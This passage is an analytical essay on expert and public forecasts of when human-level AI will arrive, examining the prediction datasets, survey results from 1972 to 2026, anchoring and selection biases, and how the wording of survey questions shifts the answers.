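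The most widely repeated finding in Armstrong and Sotala's paper was that experts and non-experts gave the same dates. They took this as a strong hint that both groups used similar psychological procedures, as one would expect if everyone anchored on the same comfortable number of years ahead.

The finding came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Another column recorded how the person had arrived at the prediction, with eight possible entries, including "causal model", "outside view", "expert authority" and "non-expert authority". In that column, 62 predictions had the entry "expert authority" and 33 had something else, the same numbers that Armstrong and Sotala had reported for experts and non-experts. They agreed that they had misread the column.

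"Expert authority" seems to have meant either that an expert had offered an intuition without further reasons or that a non-expert had relied on experts. An AI researcher who built a model therefore counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good, Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and Jürgen Schmidhuber were all in both groups, so some agreement between the groups is not surprising. The expert group also included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the 1970 *Life* article with the quotation that Minsky denied. Muehlhauser points out that the article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

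Only about ten of the 95 entries seemed to Grace to be obviously in the wrong group, so the mistaken column was not random. She still thought it measured expertise too poorly to support any conclusion about experts.

Armstrong then repeated the comparison with the four groups AI Impacts had defined, and Grace published his percentages. AGI researchers here are people working specifically on general AI, not the larger number working on narrower problems. The last column of the table gives the whole numbers that fit his percentages.

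| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Counts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 7 and 1 of 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 6 and 5 of 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 7 and 3 of 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 1 and 4 of 8 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 21 and 13 of 58 |

The groups differ a good deal, but the samples are tiny. One more person counted in the first figure of the "others" row would have raised it from 13% to 25%. Armstrong thought every group except "others" still clearly tended to predict AGI in 10 to 25 years.

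The tendency is weaker than it was in 2012, however. More than a third of all predictions then fell 16 to 25 years ahead, but in the corrected table about the same share is spread over a band 50% wider. If we again leave out predictions more than 75 years ahead, 21 of 45 (47%) fall in the wider band, compared with the 39% expected if people chose evenly between 10 and 50 years. The difference is about one standard error. After AI Impacts removed duplicates and midpoints, little evidence remained that people favor predictions of about twenty years.

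AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) reached a similar view before the error was public. It found weak evidence that people tend to predict AI in around 20 years, and little evidence that any such tendency was a bias.

### Predicting AI just before death

The same data can be used to test the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people expect a wonderful technology to arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. Kaj Sotala estimated the predictors' life expectancies and compared them with the dates they gave. In his first attempt, which counted each person once, 6 of 37 predictions (16%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. In the paper, 12 of 55 predictions (22%) did.

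The 37 predicted dates in Sotala's data do not peak around the predictor's expected death. They range from 41 years before it to 184 years after it. Six fall in the eleven-year window centered on the expected death, compared with seven in the eleven years before that window and four in the eleven years after it. Eighteen dates fall at or before the expected death and nineteen after it, close to the even split that Kevin Kelly found in his own small sample.

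AI Impacts tested the law another way. If everyone named the year of their own death, older people would give shorter horizons, and the correlation between age and horizon would be strongly negative, but it was −0.017. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few extreme values can dominate an ordinary correlation, and one person in the collection had predicted in 2012 that AI would arrive in 3012. Still, neither test supports the law.

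### Sixty years of horizons

AI Impacts edited the list before running its own tests. Its researchers removed summaries of surveys, duplicates, entries that weren't really about general AI, and some that the collectors had gathered in a biased way. They also added a few predictions they knew of. These changes cut the list from 95 entries to about 65.

The correlation of 0.13 between the year of a statement and its horizon comes from this list. If forecasters had kept predicting the same date, the correlation would have been negative. AI Impacts also compared predictions made before 2000 with later ones. For each number of years after a prediction, it calculated the share of each group that expected AI by then. The two shares never differed by more than about 15 percentage points, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

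The median predicted date was 2024 for statements made before 2000 and 2042 for later ones. Part of the difference is automatic, because nobody in 2010 could predict that AI would arrive in 1988, the median date that early AI researchers predicted. No published analysis of the dataset includes a shuffling test to measure how much of the difference is automatic.

Horizons were generally steady except in the six predictions made before 1980, which all had horizons shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each independently had an even chance of being shorter, all six would be shorter 1.6% of the time. But the six weren't independent. When Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", he added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. Predictions from a few friends who share an opinion are closer to one independent observation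 than to six.

Muehlhauser read histories of AI and tracked down the original sources of many predictions to find out how widespread this early optimism was. He concluded that enthusiasm about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some but not all of the earliest researchers thought it might take only a couple of decades. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. According to Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in ten years.

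Other prominent people were unpersuaded. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that started the field, but in 1963 he wrote that having to deal with machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever happened. John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, debated McCarthy and Minsky on a panel in 1961 and told McCarthy that he was "not at all converted". Most early papers on AI don't mention timing. When Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists in 1972, 42% expected adult human-level systems to take more than fifty years.

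Shannon and Pierce gave no year, so none of the 95 dated predictions is theirs. Their absence makes the early field look more uniformly optimistic than it was. Muehlhauser guessed that he might well have believed people like Simon and Minsky if he had been alive then and talked mostly to them, but that forty hours of serious study would probably have brought him closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce.

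After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the early failures. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, narrow programs that imitated specialists' decisions. The collectors found only three dated predictions by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three came from extrapolating computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's.

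The list has hardly any entries from those two decades, so it can't show whether horizons lengthened when the field stalled, and it is hard to say whether forecasters learned from delay. Many forecasters appear to have responded by no longer naming dates, a change of mind that a collection of dates can't include. The horizon looks steady across sixty years partly because the people whose horizons had lengthened most gave no dates.

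### Who speaks and who gets written down

Someone who expects AI in 100 years has little reason to write a book about it, unlike someone who expects it in 20. A collection of predictions may therefore not include people with distant dates until those dates get closer, while people whose dates have passed drop out. As a result, a collector could find that predictions in every decade put AI about 20 years away, even if no one had changed their date.

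AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* lists several reasons why published predictions might skew toward earlier dates. People prefer to state surprising opinions. They also worry more about events that seem close, and publishers are more interested in such events. Collectors add another bias when they record only one side of a disagreement. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The MIRI list included Kurzweil's side but left out Kapor's, because "not by 2029" doesn't sound like a date.

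In another case, someone had apparently asked a group whether AI would come within 70 years, much later, or never. The collectors entered the "within 70 years" answers as several predictions of 70 years and ignored the others. When opinions in the group vary widely, a prediction recorded this way depends mainly on which number the questioner chose. AI Impacts tried to remove such entries, but the same thing can happen unnoticed. For example, if ten people write books about 2050, those who expect AI before then will mention it and the others may not.

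AI Impacts estimated the bias in public statements by comparing them with surveys of similar people, who answer because someone asked. The median date was 2062 for AI researchers in one set of interviews and 2051 for comparable public statements. For attendees at a 2009 conference on AGI, the median was 2040, against 2033 for comparable statements. But a separate group of AGI researchers gave a slightly earlier date than the one in public statements, and about half of the comparisons showed no clear difference. AI Impacts put the bias at less than a decade.

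Career choice may matter more. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect AI soon are more likely to go into the field, and especially into AGI research. Among statements made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, and 2101 for the six people outside AI and futurism. Thirteen of the 41 statements came from AGI researchers, who made up a far smaller share of the profession.

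AGI researchers may have predicted earlier dates because they knew more, so subtracting the two-decade gap as bias could overcorrect. AI Impacts acknowledged this possibility and treated the gap as a rough upper bound on the selection effect.

The collectors' own social circle probably also influenced the list. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 edited predictions came from three sources. Five were from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, and one of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, belonged to the futurist group. Contractors with social ties to machine-learning researchers might have found quite different predictions. Muehlhauser advised against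 drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the list.

Even people who answered the same question weren't always forecasting the same thing. Kruel asked when AI would be roughly as good as humans. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, took this to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, regardless of what it can do. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's pioneers, rephrased the question as when AI could do around 80% of human jobs. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, suspected that differences like these run through the whole collection. She had also looked for reasoning behind the predictions and found little, so she guessed that most were close to gut reactions. If she was right, they were especially open to anchoring, but there is no record of how people arrived at them that would show whether it happened.

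### Counting the famous years

The most direct test for anchoring on a canonical date would be to count how many people named 2029, 2030, 2045 and 2050, and compare each count with those for the years next to it. Nobody appears to have published such a count for the MIRI list, although both versions of the spreadsheet are public.

The nearest thing to a test of whether predictions cluster on particular years is a comment under Armstrong's first blog post. A reader copied his chart of horizons into Microsoft Paint and drew diagonal lines across it to show which predictions named the same calendar year. The early ones seemed to gather around 2000. A large later group favored the 2020s and 2030s, a smaller one lay between about 2080 and 2110, and four people had chosen 2200, which the reader thought was because it is a round number in the far future. Another reader objected that clusters found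 this way in so few points probably wouldn't hold up under closer examination. The groups are also decades wide, so they can't show whether people were drawn to 2029 or 2045 in particular.

A proper count would have to check each prediction's original wording, since the midpoint of a predicted range can fall on 2050 by accident. It would also have to separate one person repeating a date from several people agreeing on it. For example, if Kurzweil says 2029 in four interviews, that should count as one opinion. The 2012 paper kept such repeats. AI Impacts removed predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart, but I. J. Good's forecasts from 1959 and 1970 could both stay under that rule. No published test on this data distinguishes repetition from agreement in the choice of year.

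Armstrong and Sotala noted that gaps of fifty years between expert predictions were common, which limits how strongly everyone can have anchored on one date. If all forecasters gave half the weight to 2045, two people whose answers were fifty years apart would have had private estimates a hundred years apart. In a LessWrong discussion of their paper, *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to*, Armstrong said that predictors very rarely cited one another. Kurzweil was an exception, but people usually quoted him to say he was wrong.

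But a commenter there replied that forecasters can influence one another without citing one another. He had been collecting forecasts of the 2012 US election and knew from the forecasters' blogs that they all read one another, which nobody could have guessed from the forecasts alone. He saw no way to test for a consensus on AI except to wait and see whether experts still named years around 2040 when the 2020s and 2030s came.

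*2025 in ai predictions*, by the blogger jessicata, sorts quoted statements made during 2025 by the year they concern. It lists 10 under 2028, 3 under 2029, 16 under 2030 and 3 under 2031. Many of the statements are about something narrower than AGI, such as mathematics or the cost of computing clusters. She calls the list a convenience sample and says that she prefers specific predictions about the near term, so it can't show that people have abandoned 2040.

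Only five of the sixteen entries in the peak at 2030, a cluster jessicata herself remarks on, mention that year. Ten say "five years" or give a range that ends at five years, and the last refers to the second half of the decade. The peak looks like a preference for a round year, but most of these people had rounded the number of years until AGI, and 2030 came from adding that number to 2025.

The list shows no sign of anchoring on Kurzweil's forecast of 2029. Only one of the three entries under that year names it; the others refer to the end of a presidential term and the end of the decade. Jessicata listed "within 5 years" under the last year of the range, whereas Armstrong's midpoint rule would have put it under 2027.

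## Expert surveys from 1972 to 2026

Surveys avoid some of the selection that distorts collections of public predictions. Most surveys since 2009 have also asked for the year that goes with a stated probability, so nobody has to guess what a respondent meant by "within thirty years". AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, last updated January 2024) lists twenty surveys.

The table below covers the surveys with a usable median for something like human-level AI. Several are named after the person who ran them: Donald Michie, William Bainbridge, Bruce Klein, Alexander Kruel, Toby Walsh, Ross Gruetzemacher and Baobao Zhang. AI@50 was a conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, and AGI-09 was a 2009 meeting of people working on general AI. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts, and their paper *Future Progress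 in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) also reprints results from several older polls.

AI Impacts runs the largest survey series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). It asks experts when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Year | Who answered | What they were dating | Median year | Horizon |
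|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie | 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Intelligence at adult human level | 2022 | 50 years |
| Bainbridge | 2005 | 26 contributors to reports on new technologies | Machines equivalent in function to the human brain | 2085 | 80 |
| AI@50 | 2006 | 123 conference attendees | Simulation of every aspect of human intelligence | after 2056 | over 50 |
| Klein | 2007 | 888 people, mostly of unknown background | AI that surpasses human-level intelligence | 2030–2050 | 23–43 |
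| AGI-09 | 2009 | 21 attendees | Passing the Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| Oxford winter conference | 2011 | 35 attendees | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 | 39 |
| Kruel | 2011–12 | 37 interviewees, about half in AGI research | AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2035 | about 24 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Machines that do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 | about 28 |
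| ESPAI | 2016 | 259 machine-learning researchers | HLMI | 2061 | 45 |
| Walsh | 2017 | 200 AI experts | Human-level AI | 2061 | 44 |
| Gruetzemacher | 2018 | 164 conference authors and attendees | Human-level AI | 2074 | 56 |
| Zhang | 2019 | 296 machine-learning researchers | Human-level AI | 2059 (often quoted as 2060) | 40 |
| ESPAI | 2022 | 461 machine-learning researchers | HLMI | 2060 | 38 |
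| ESPAI | 2023 | 1,714 AI researchers | HLMI | 2047 | 24 |

Michie's published graph of the 1972 survey has only five answers: 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. The middle respondent chose 50, but might have had 35 in mind if those were the only options. AI Impacts points out that even so, the typical computer scientist of 1972 put human-level AI further away than most later groups did.

At AI@50, 41% of the audience answered "more than 50 years" and another 41% answered "never". Six years later, Müller and Bostrom also offered a "never" option, and only 4% chose it when asked for the year with a 50% chance. The two surveys had different audiences and asked about different events. AI@50 asked about simulating "every aspect" of intelligence, a phrase from the 1955 proposal that launched the field. That is a much harder target than the one Müller and Bostrom used, which was doing most jobs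 about as well as a typical worker.

### The calendar test on mixed surveys

Twelve of the fourteen rows have a single median year, so we can fit the line from the calendar test to them. A slope of 0 means a fixed date and a slope of 1 means a fixed horizon. The slope is 0.66, but it falls to 0.00 without Michie's survey and rises to 1.5 if Bainbridge's survey of 26 people is also left out. The choice of which small surveys to include can therefore support a fixed date, a fixed horizon or something in between.

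The test fails because the surveys differ in more than their year. Walsh put his question to three groups in the same year, and the median was 2061 for AI experts, 2065 for roboticists and 2039 for 548 non-experts. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median was 2040 for people at two conferences on AGI, 2048 for people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 both for a Greek association of AI researchers and for the hundred most-cited authors in the field. (AI Impacts' list gives 2040 for the most-cited authors, but that is the median for all four groups together.) These gaps of ten or twenty years between groups are as large as any shift that running a survey a decade later could produce.

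Refusals can also skew a survey's results. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher best known for arguing that AI would fail, told Müller and Bostrom he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They worried that other sceptics had also refused, so they pressed a random sample of non-respondents to answer, and three did. The two most-cited authors among them expected human-level machines earlier than the median of their group, and the attendee of the philosophy conference expected such machines much later. Three answers are too few to show whether refusals skewed the results.

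### Why the medians gathered in the 2040s

Between 2009 and 2013, seven groups gave a median year for human-level AI, counting Müller and Bostrom's four groups separately. The years were 2040, 2050, 2035, 2040, 2048, 2050 and 2050. Their average is 2044.7, which rounds to 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. The average horizon is 33 years, close to the thirty of Platt's law. These medians could therefore be cited as evidence of anchoring on either Kurzweil's date or a thirty-year horizon.

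More surveys from the same period would not have helped much in telling whether forecasters were anchored on a date or on a number of years. Someone fixed on 2045 would have placed AGI 36 years ahead in 2009 and 32 years ahead in 2013. Someone fixed on 33 years would have named 2042 and then 2046. Over that period, the two habits differ by only four years in how far they move the predicted date, which is hard to detect when the groups' medians differed by up to fifteen years.

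Rounding played a part. Six of the seven medians end in 0 or 5, when only one or two would be expected to if people had no preference for round years. Müller and Bostrom's respondents picked from a list of every year from 2012 to 5000, so the form did not push them toward 2050. But the median of a small group is one person's answer, or the average of two, so it will usually be a round year if most people in the group think in decades. A group whose members privately favored 2044 and 2046 could easily report 2040 or 2050.

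The agreement could equally well come from respondents looking at the same evidence, such as the hardware extrapolations of Moravec and Kurzweil. Some of it arises because the same people appear in more than one group of respondents. Müller and Bostrom mention that the 2011 Oxford group overlapped significantly with the one at AGI-09. They also counted anyone who belonged to two of their own four groups in both.

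Müller and Bostrom's survey gives some reason to doubt that the dates came from evidence. Before asking for a year, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most to human-level machines, partly so that respondents would think about what was involved. The groups disagreed sharply. Whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software, was chosen by 46% of the AGI group and none of the most-cited authors. Yet Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. If respondents had based their dates on a view of how the machine would be built, some correlation should have appeared, although 170 people choosing among seventeen options is not a sensitive test.

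The economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfield had moved toward human-level ability in the past twenty years, instead of asking them for a date. About half of the answers were between 5% and 10%, and of the six experts who commented on the pace, only one saw it speeding up. At 10% every twenty years, reaching human level would take 200 years. Other AI experts who were asked for a year were naming the 2040s. Either they expected a speed-up that Hanson's experts had not noticed, or they did not base their dates on the progress they had seen. I would not put much weight on ten conversations, and neither did AI Impacts. It put similar questions to respondents in 2016 and, at first glance, did not get such distant dates.

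Of all these surveys, ESPAI comes closest to showing how such dates respond to news.

### Six years at 2060

AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences almost identical questions. It also asks some of them about the "full automation of labor" (FAOL), when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance within fifteen years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's points, averages the curves, and finds the year when the average reaches 50%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

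| Event and probability | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 2025 (9 years ahead) | 2029 (7) | 2027 (4) |
| HLMI, 50% | 2061 (45) | 2060 (38) | 2047 (24) |
| FAOL, 10% | 2036 (20) | 2050 (28) | 2037 (14) |
| FAOL, 50% | 2138 (122) | 2164 (142) | 2116 (93) |

From 2016 to 2022 the median date for HLMI barely changed. If the horizon had stayed at 45 years, the median would have moved to 2067. Zhang's 2019 survey, which drew on the same two conferences as the first two rounds of ESPAI, fits this pattern with a median of 2059. Announcing the second round, Grace (2022) correctly wrote that the timeline had become "about eight years shorter", as the horizon had shrunk from 45 years to 37 (later corrected to 38). Nearly all of that shortening came from the six years that had passed between the rounds, not from a change of mind about the date.

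A steady median near 2060 doesn't establish that researchers were anchored. They could have been repeating a number they knew, because the 2016 results got a lot of attention, but a forecaster with no anchor could also have stayed near 2060. The 2016 average gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025. Suppose that seven of those ten percentage points belonged to the years before the 2022 survey. After those years passed without HLMI, the chance of arrival by 2061 should have dropped from 50% to 43/93, or about 46%, and the median should have moved a few years later. Mildly good news about AI would have been enough to offset that change. The 10% date did move four years later, as it should when the earliest possible arrival dates pass without HLMI.

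The FAOL answers from the same surveys don't look anchored. The median date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, so the forecast horizon grew by 20 years. But only 97 people answered in 2016 and 202 in 2022, and a median more than a century away is very unstable because it depends on how many respondents think in centuries and how many in decades.

### The thirteen-year jump

Fourteen months after the 2022 survey, the median forecast had moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL. As proportions of the forecast horizon, these changes were nearly the same. The time to a 50% chance shrank by 37% for HLMI and 35% for FAOL, and the time to a 10% chance shrank by 43% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL. This is roughly what would happen if researchers had kept the same view of how much work remained but decided that the field was doing it about one and a half times as fast.

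The change was too large to be sampling noise. Grace and colleagues compared average answers, with the extremes trimmed off, among respondents who had to name the year for a given probability. The average for HLMI moved 12.5 years earlier (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years), and the average for FAOL moved 37.5 years earlier (13 to 62 years).

The analysis did not cause the change between the two surveys either, since AI Impacts processed both years in the same way. But the median does depend on the analysis. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the HLMI and FAOL answers from 2023, took the median of respondents' probabilities instead of the mean that AI Impacts used, and got 2073. He recommends reporting a range instead of a single year. He also found that people quote the HLMI result far more often than the FAOL one, so the HLMI median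 of 2047 has a good chance of becoming an anchor itself.

A wider pool of respondents is the most obvious alternative explanation. In 2022 AI Impacts invited a random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors. In 2023 it invited every author it could reach from six venues, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. If authors at the new venues expected HLMI much sooner, the median could have moved without anybody changing their mind. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with the full sample and found very similar opinions on the questions they checked.

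Other changes in the mix of respondents can't account for the jump. The largest reported difference between groups is that people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Even if their share of the sample had risen from zero to 100%, that would explain only 11 years, and a more realistic rise of twenty percentage points would explain about two. Years in the field and number of citations made no significant difference.

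The people ChatGPT drew into the field were not in the sample either. AI Impacts invited authors who had published in 2022, and ChatGPT came out on November 30 of that year, so nearly all of them had written their papers before it existed. The sample could still have changed if different kinds of people chose to answer. In 2023, industry researchers were only 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and that figure could have been different a year earlier. But only 7.6% of respondents said they had given the timing of HLMI "a great deal" of thought, so an influx of enthusiasts is unlikely to have moved the median.

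### News or a change in the climate of opinion

The researchers had much the same background as before but gave much earlier dates. Between the surveys, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, its competitors had released their own chatbots, and two public letters about the dangers of AI had made headlines. Researchers may have changed their forecasts because the new systems were better than they had expected. Their sense of what was normal to say may also have changed.

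The survey's shorter-range questions help to separate the two. AI Impacts asked about 32 specific tasks in both years. Their expected dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. This shift is much smaller than thirteen years, but most of the tasks were less than ten years away to begin with, so their dates had less room to move.

The changes in forecasts for individual tasks are more informative than the average change. Forecasts for seven of the 32 tasks changed by a statistically significant amount, where chance alone would produce one or two. Five of those seven tasks involve speech or writing: transcribing noisy speech, translating speech in a new language, writing a bestseller, and answering two kinds of open-ended question. The expected time until an AI could write a bestselling novel or story fell by about six years, and the expected time until one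 could answer questions without a definite answer fell by five. Forecasts for folding laundry and assembling Lego hardly changed, nor did the forecast for truck driving, which AI Impacts asked about separately.

By my count, eleven of the 32 tasks are about language. If the seven had been drawn at random, five or more of them would have been language tasks only about 3% of the time. I sorted the tasks after seeing the results, and some of the estimates are loose (the one for laundry could be off by four years in either direction). Still, this is the pattern I would expect from people who had spent a year watching language models improve, whereas general excitement would have moved the laundry forecast earlier too.

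The answers about risk are also hard to explain by a change of mood. The public letters of 2023 were about danger, and one was specifically about extinction, so researchers who were simply absorbing the headlines should have raised their estimates of the danger. But the median chance of AI causing human extinction or something similar was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, and the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome fell from 48% to 38%. Their views on whether AI would set off explosive technological progress after HLMI remained stable, as they had been since 2016.

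The evidence therefore favors news as the cause of at least part of the jump, but the data can't show how much. ESPAI surveys a new sample each time, so a thirteen-year shift in the average could mean that everyone moved thirteen years, or that a third of respondents moved about forty and the rest didn't move. The data also can't rule out that some respondents followed their colleagues, though that would have been hard. When AI Impacts asked how much respondents disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much". But in Adamczewski's combined analysis, the middle half of respondents gave full automation by 2048 anything from a 1% to a 60% chance, so many of the people who thought they were close to the consensus must have been wrong about where it was.

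The 2022 median probably did little to make the 2023 forecasts later. The 2023 invitations linked to earlier ESPAI surveys, so respondents could easily have looked up the 2022 median before answering. If all of them had done so, and had given it the 36% weight that the wheel of fortune got in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, their median without the anchor would have been about 2040 instead of the reported 2047. Few people can have studied the links that closely, so this is close to a worst case.

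### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that ends "sooner than we thought". The announcement gives no median year. The median would still be about 2047 if researchers had anchored on a date, and about 2048 if they had anchored on a number of years ahead. The subtitle suggests that it is earlier than both.

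Judging by AI progress since then, moving the forecasts earlier again would have been right. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored several groups' forecasts against eighteen months of progress. AI experts did better than superforecasters (people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments) but still underestimated progress. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. These forecasts were about near-term capabilities, and someone can underestimate those and still be right about when AGI will arrive. But the results make it hard to argue that researchers overreacted in 2023.

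Survey results may also depend on which researchers are asked. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies building the most advanced systems. If university researchers also expect AGI later, a survey that industry researchers are less likely to answer will have a somewhat later median than the whole field would. The median would also move whenever the share of respondents from industry changed.

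Some recent surveys do not include a question about the year AGI will arrive. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on one such survey, which made news because more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

The nearest equivalent from 2026 is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people repeatedly. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel's median forecast in spring 2026 was that AGI would arrive in 2050, with AGI defined as outperforming the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. That is 24 years ahead, the same horizon that ESPAI found in 2023. The match is not a clean example of Platt's law, because the two surveys asked different people about different events.

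## Experiments that change the wording of the question

The thirteen-year jump in ESPAI's median between 2022 and 2023 is hard to explain because so much changed between the two surveys. An experiment avoids this problem by changing only the wording. If survey software picks a wording at random for each respondent, both groups answer in the same weeks, after the same news. With hundreds of people in each group, their other differences mostly cancel out, so a large gap between their answers must come from the wording.

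This kind of experiment shows how settled the forecasts are. Someone who has worked out when AGI will arrive should give much the same answer to any reasonable question about it, but a person making up an answer on the spot is likely to start from the numbers in the question. The experiment can't show how strongly forecasters in general are drawn to 2029 or 2050, because both groups in the experiment know those years.

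### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts has run such an experiment in ESPAI since 2016. In 2023, a random half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities question). The other half estimated how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years question). Each person got the same type of question throughout the survey. Both types of answer are points on a curve of probability over time, so a respondent with a definite view would give the same curve either way.

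They didn't. These are the median raw answers from 2023, which Adamczewski published as they stood before anyone fitted curves to them:

| Event | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within a given number of years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

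People asked to name years gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance within 20 years, while people asked to name probabilities didn't reach 50% until 40 years. The time until a 10% chance also doubled, from 5 years to 10. Curve-fitting has little to do with the gap, because Grace and colleagues found the same ratio after fitting curves to the answers, with medians 17 and 34 years ahead. ESPAI's published median of 2047 combines both groups. It would have been about 2040 if the survey had asked only for years, and about 2057 if it had asked only for probabilities.

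The difference between the two wordings is larger than the thirteen-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The wording can't have caused that shift, though, because AI Impacts used both wordings in both years. Even the later of the two 2023 medians was earlier than the combined median from 2022.

The two groups gave very different answers about single occupations. Half of the people asked for the probability that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043 said 50% or less. Of those asked for the year when the probability would reach 50%, only about 15% named a year after 2043. The median probability for 2073 was 90%, but well over 85% of those asked when it would reach 90% named a year before 2073.

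Zhang's 2019 survey found the same effect with a looser definition of human-level AI, which required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues report that people asked the fixed-probabilities question gave timelines 57% shorter than people asked the fixed-years question. In a statistical model that included respondents' backgrounds and the features of the survey, the type of question was the only significant predictor of a person's timeline.

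The type of question also complicates comparisons between surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years and got a median of 28 years, while the 2016 ESPAI mixed the two types of question and got 45. In 2023, mixing them raised the median by about 40%, from 17 years to 24. The same adjustment would raise Müller and Bostrom's median to about 40 years, closing about two thirds of the gap with the ESPAI. This is only a rough guide because the two surveys also had different respondents and definitions, but much of the apparent shift toward later dates between 2013 and 2016 could have come from the type of question.

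### Where the answers might come from

All six HLMI medians in the table are round numbers when given as horizons, but not as dates. Counting from 2023, horizons of 5, 20 and 50 years end in 2028, 2043 and 2073.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have experiences of its own, such as perceiving or feeling pain. People who had to name a year gave a calendar year, not a number of years from now. The researchers' medians were 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. These are round calendar years but not round numbers of years ahead (6, 26 and 76). The public's medians for 10% and 50% were the same as the researchers'. It's unlikely that both groups had evidence pointing to exactly 2030 and 2050.

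People seem to round their answers in whatever unit the survey asks for, which can affect the calendar test. If a survey asks "in how many years?" and people keep replying "20", its median date will move a year later each year, which will look like Platt's law. If it asks for a date and people keep replying "2050", the median date will appear fixed. ESPAI asks for a number of years, yet its median date stayed the same from 2016 to 2022, so rounding doesn't explain that result.

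It's less clear why asking for probabilities leads to later dates than asking for years. One guess is that people who are unsure give probabilities closer to the middle of the scale. That would lower their probabilities for distant years but raise them for near ones, whereas the fixed-years group gave lower probabilities for both. It gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, compared with over 20% for the other group if we draw a straight line between that group's 5-year and 20-year points.

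Another explanation is that a fixed-probabilities question assumes AGI will arrive. Someone who has to say when the chance will reach 90% is under some pressure to accept that it will. Dreksler and colleagues did not let respondents answer "never", and warn that this may have made the dates too early. But ESPAI respondents could write "never", which AI Impacts counted as 100 million years in 2023, and the gap still appeared. However, few people may think of writing "never" in a box that asks for a number.

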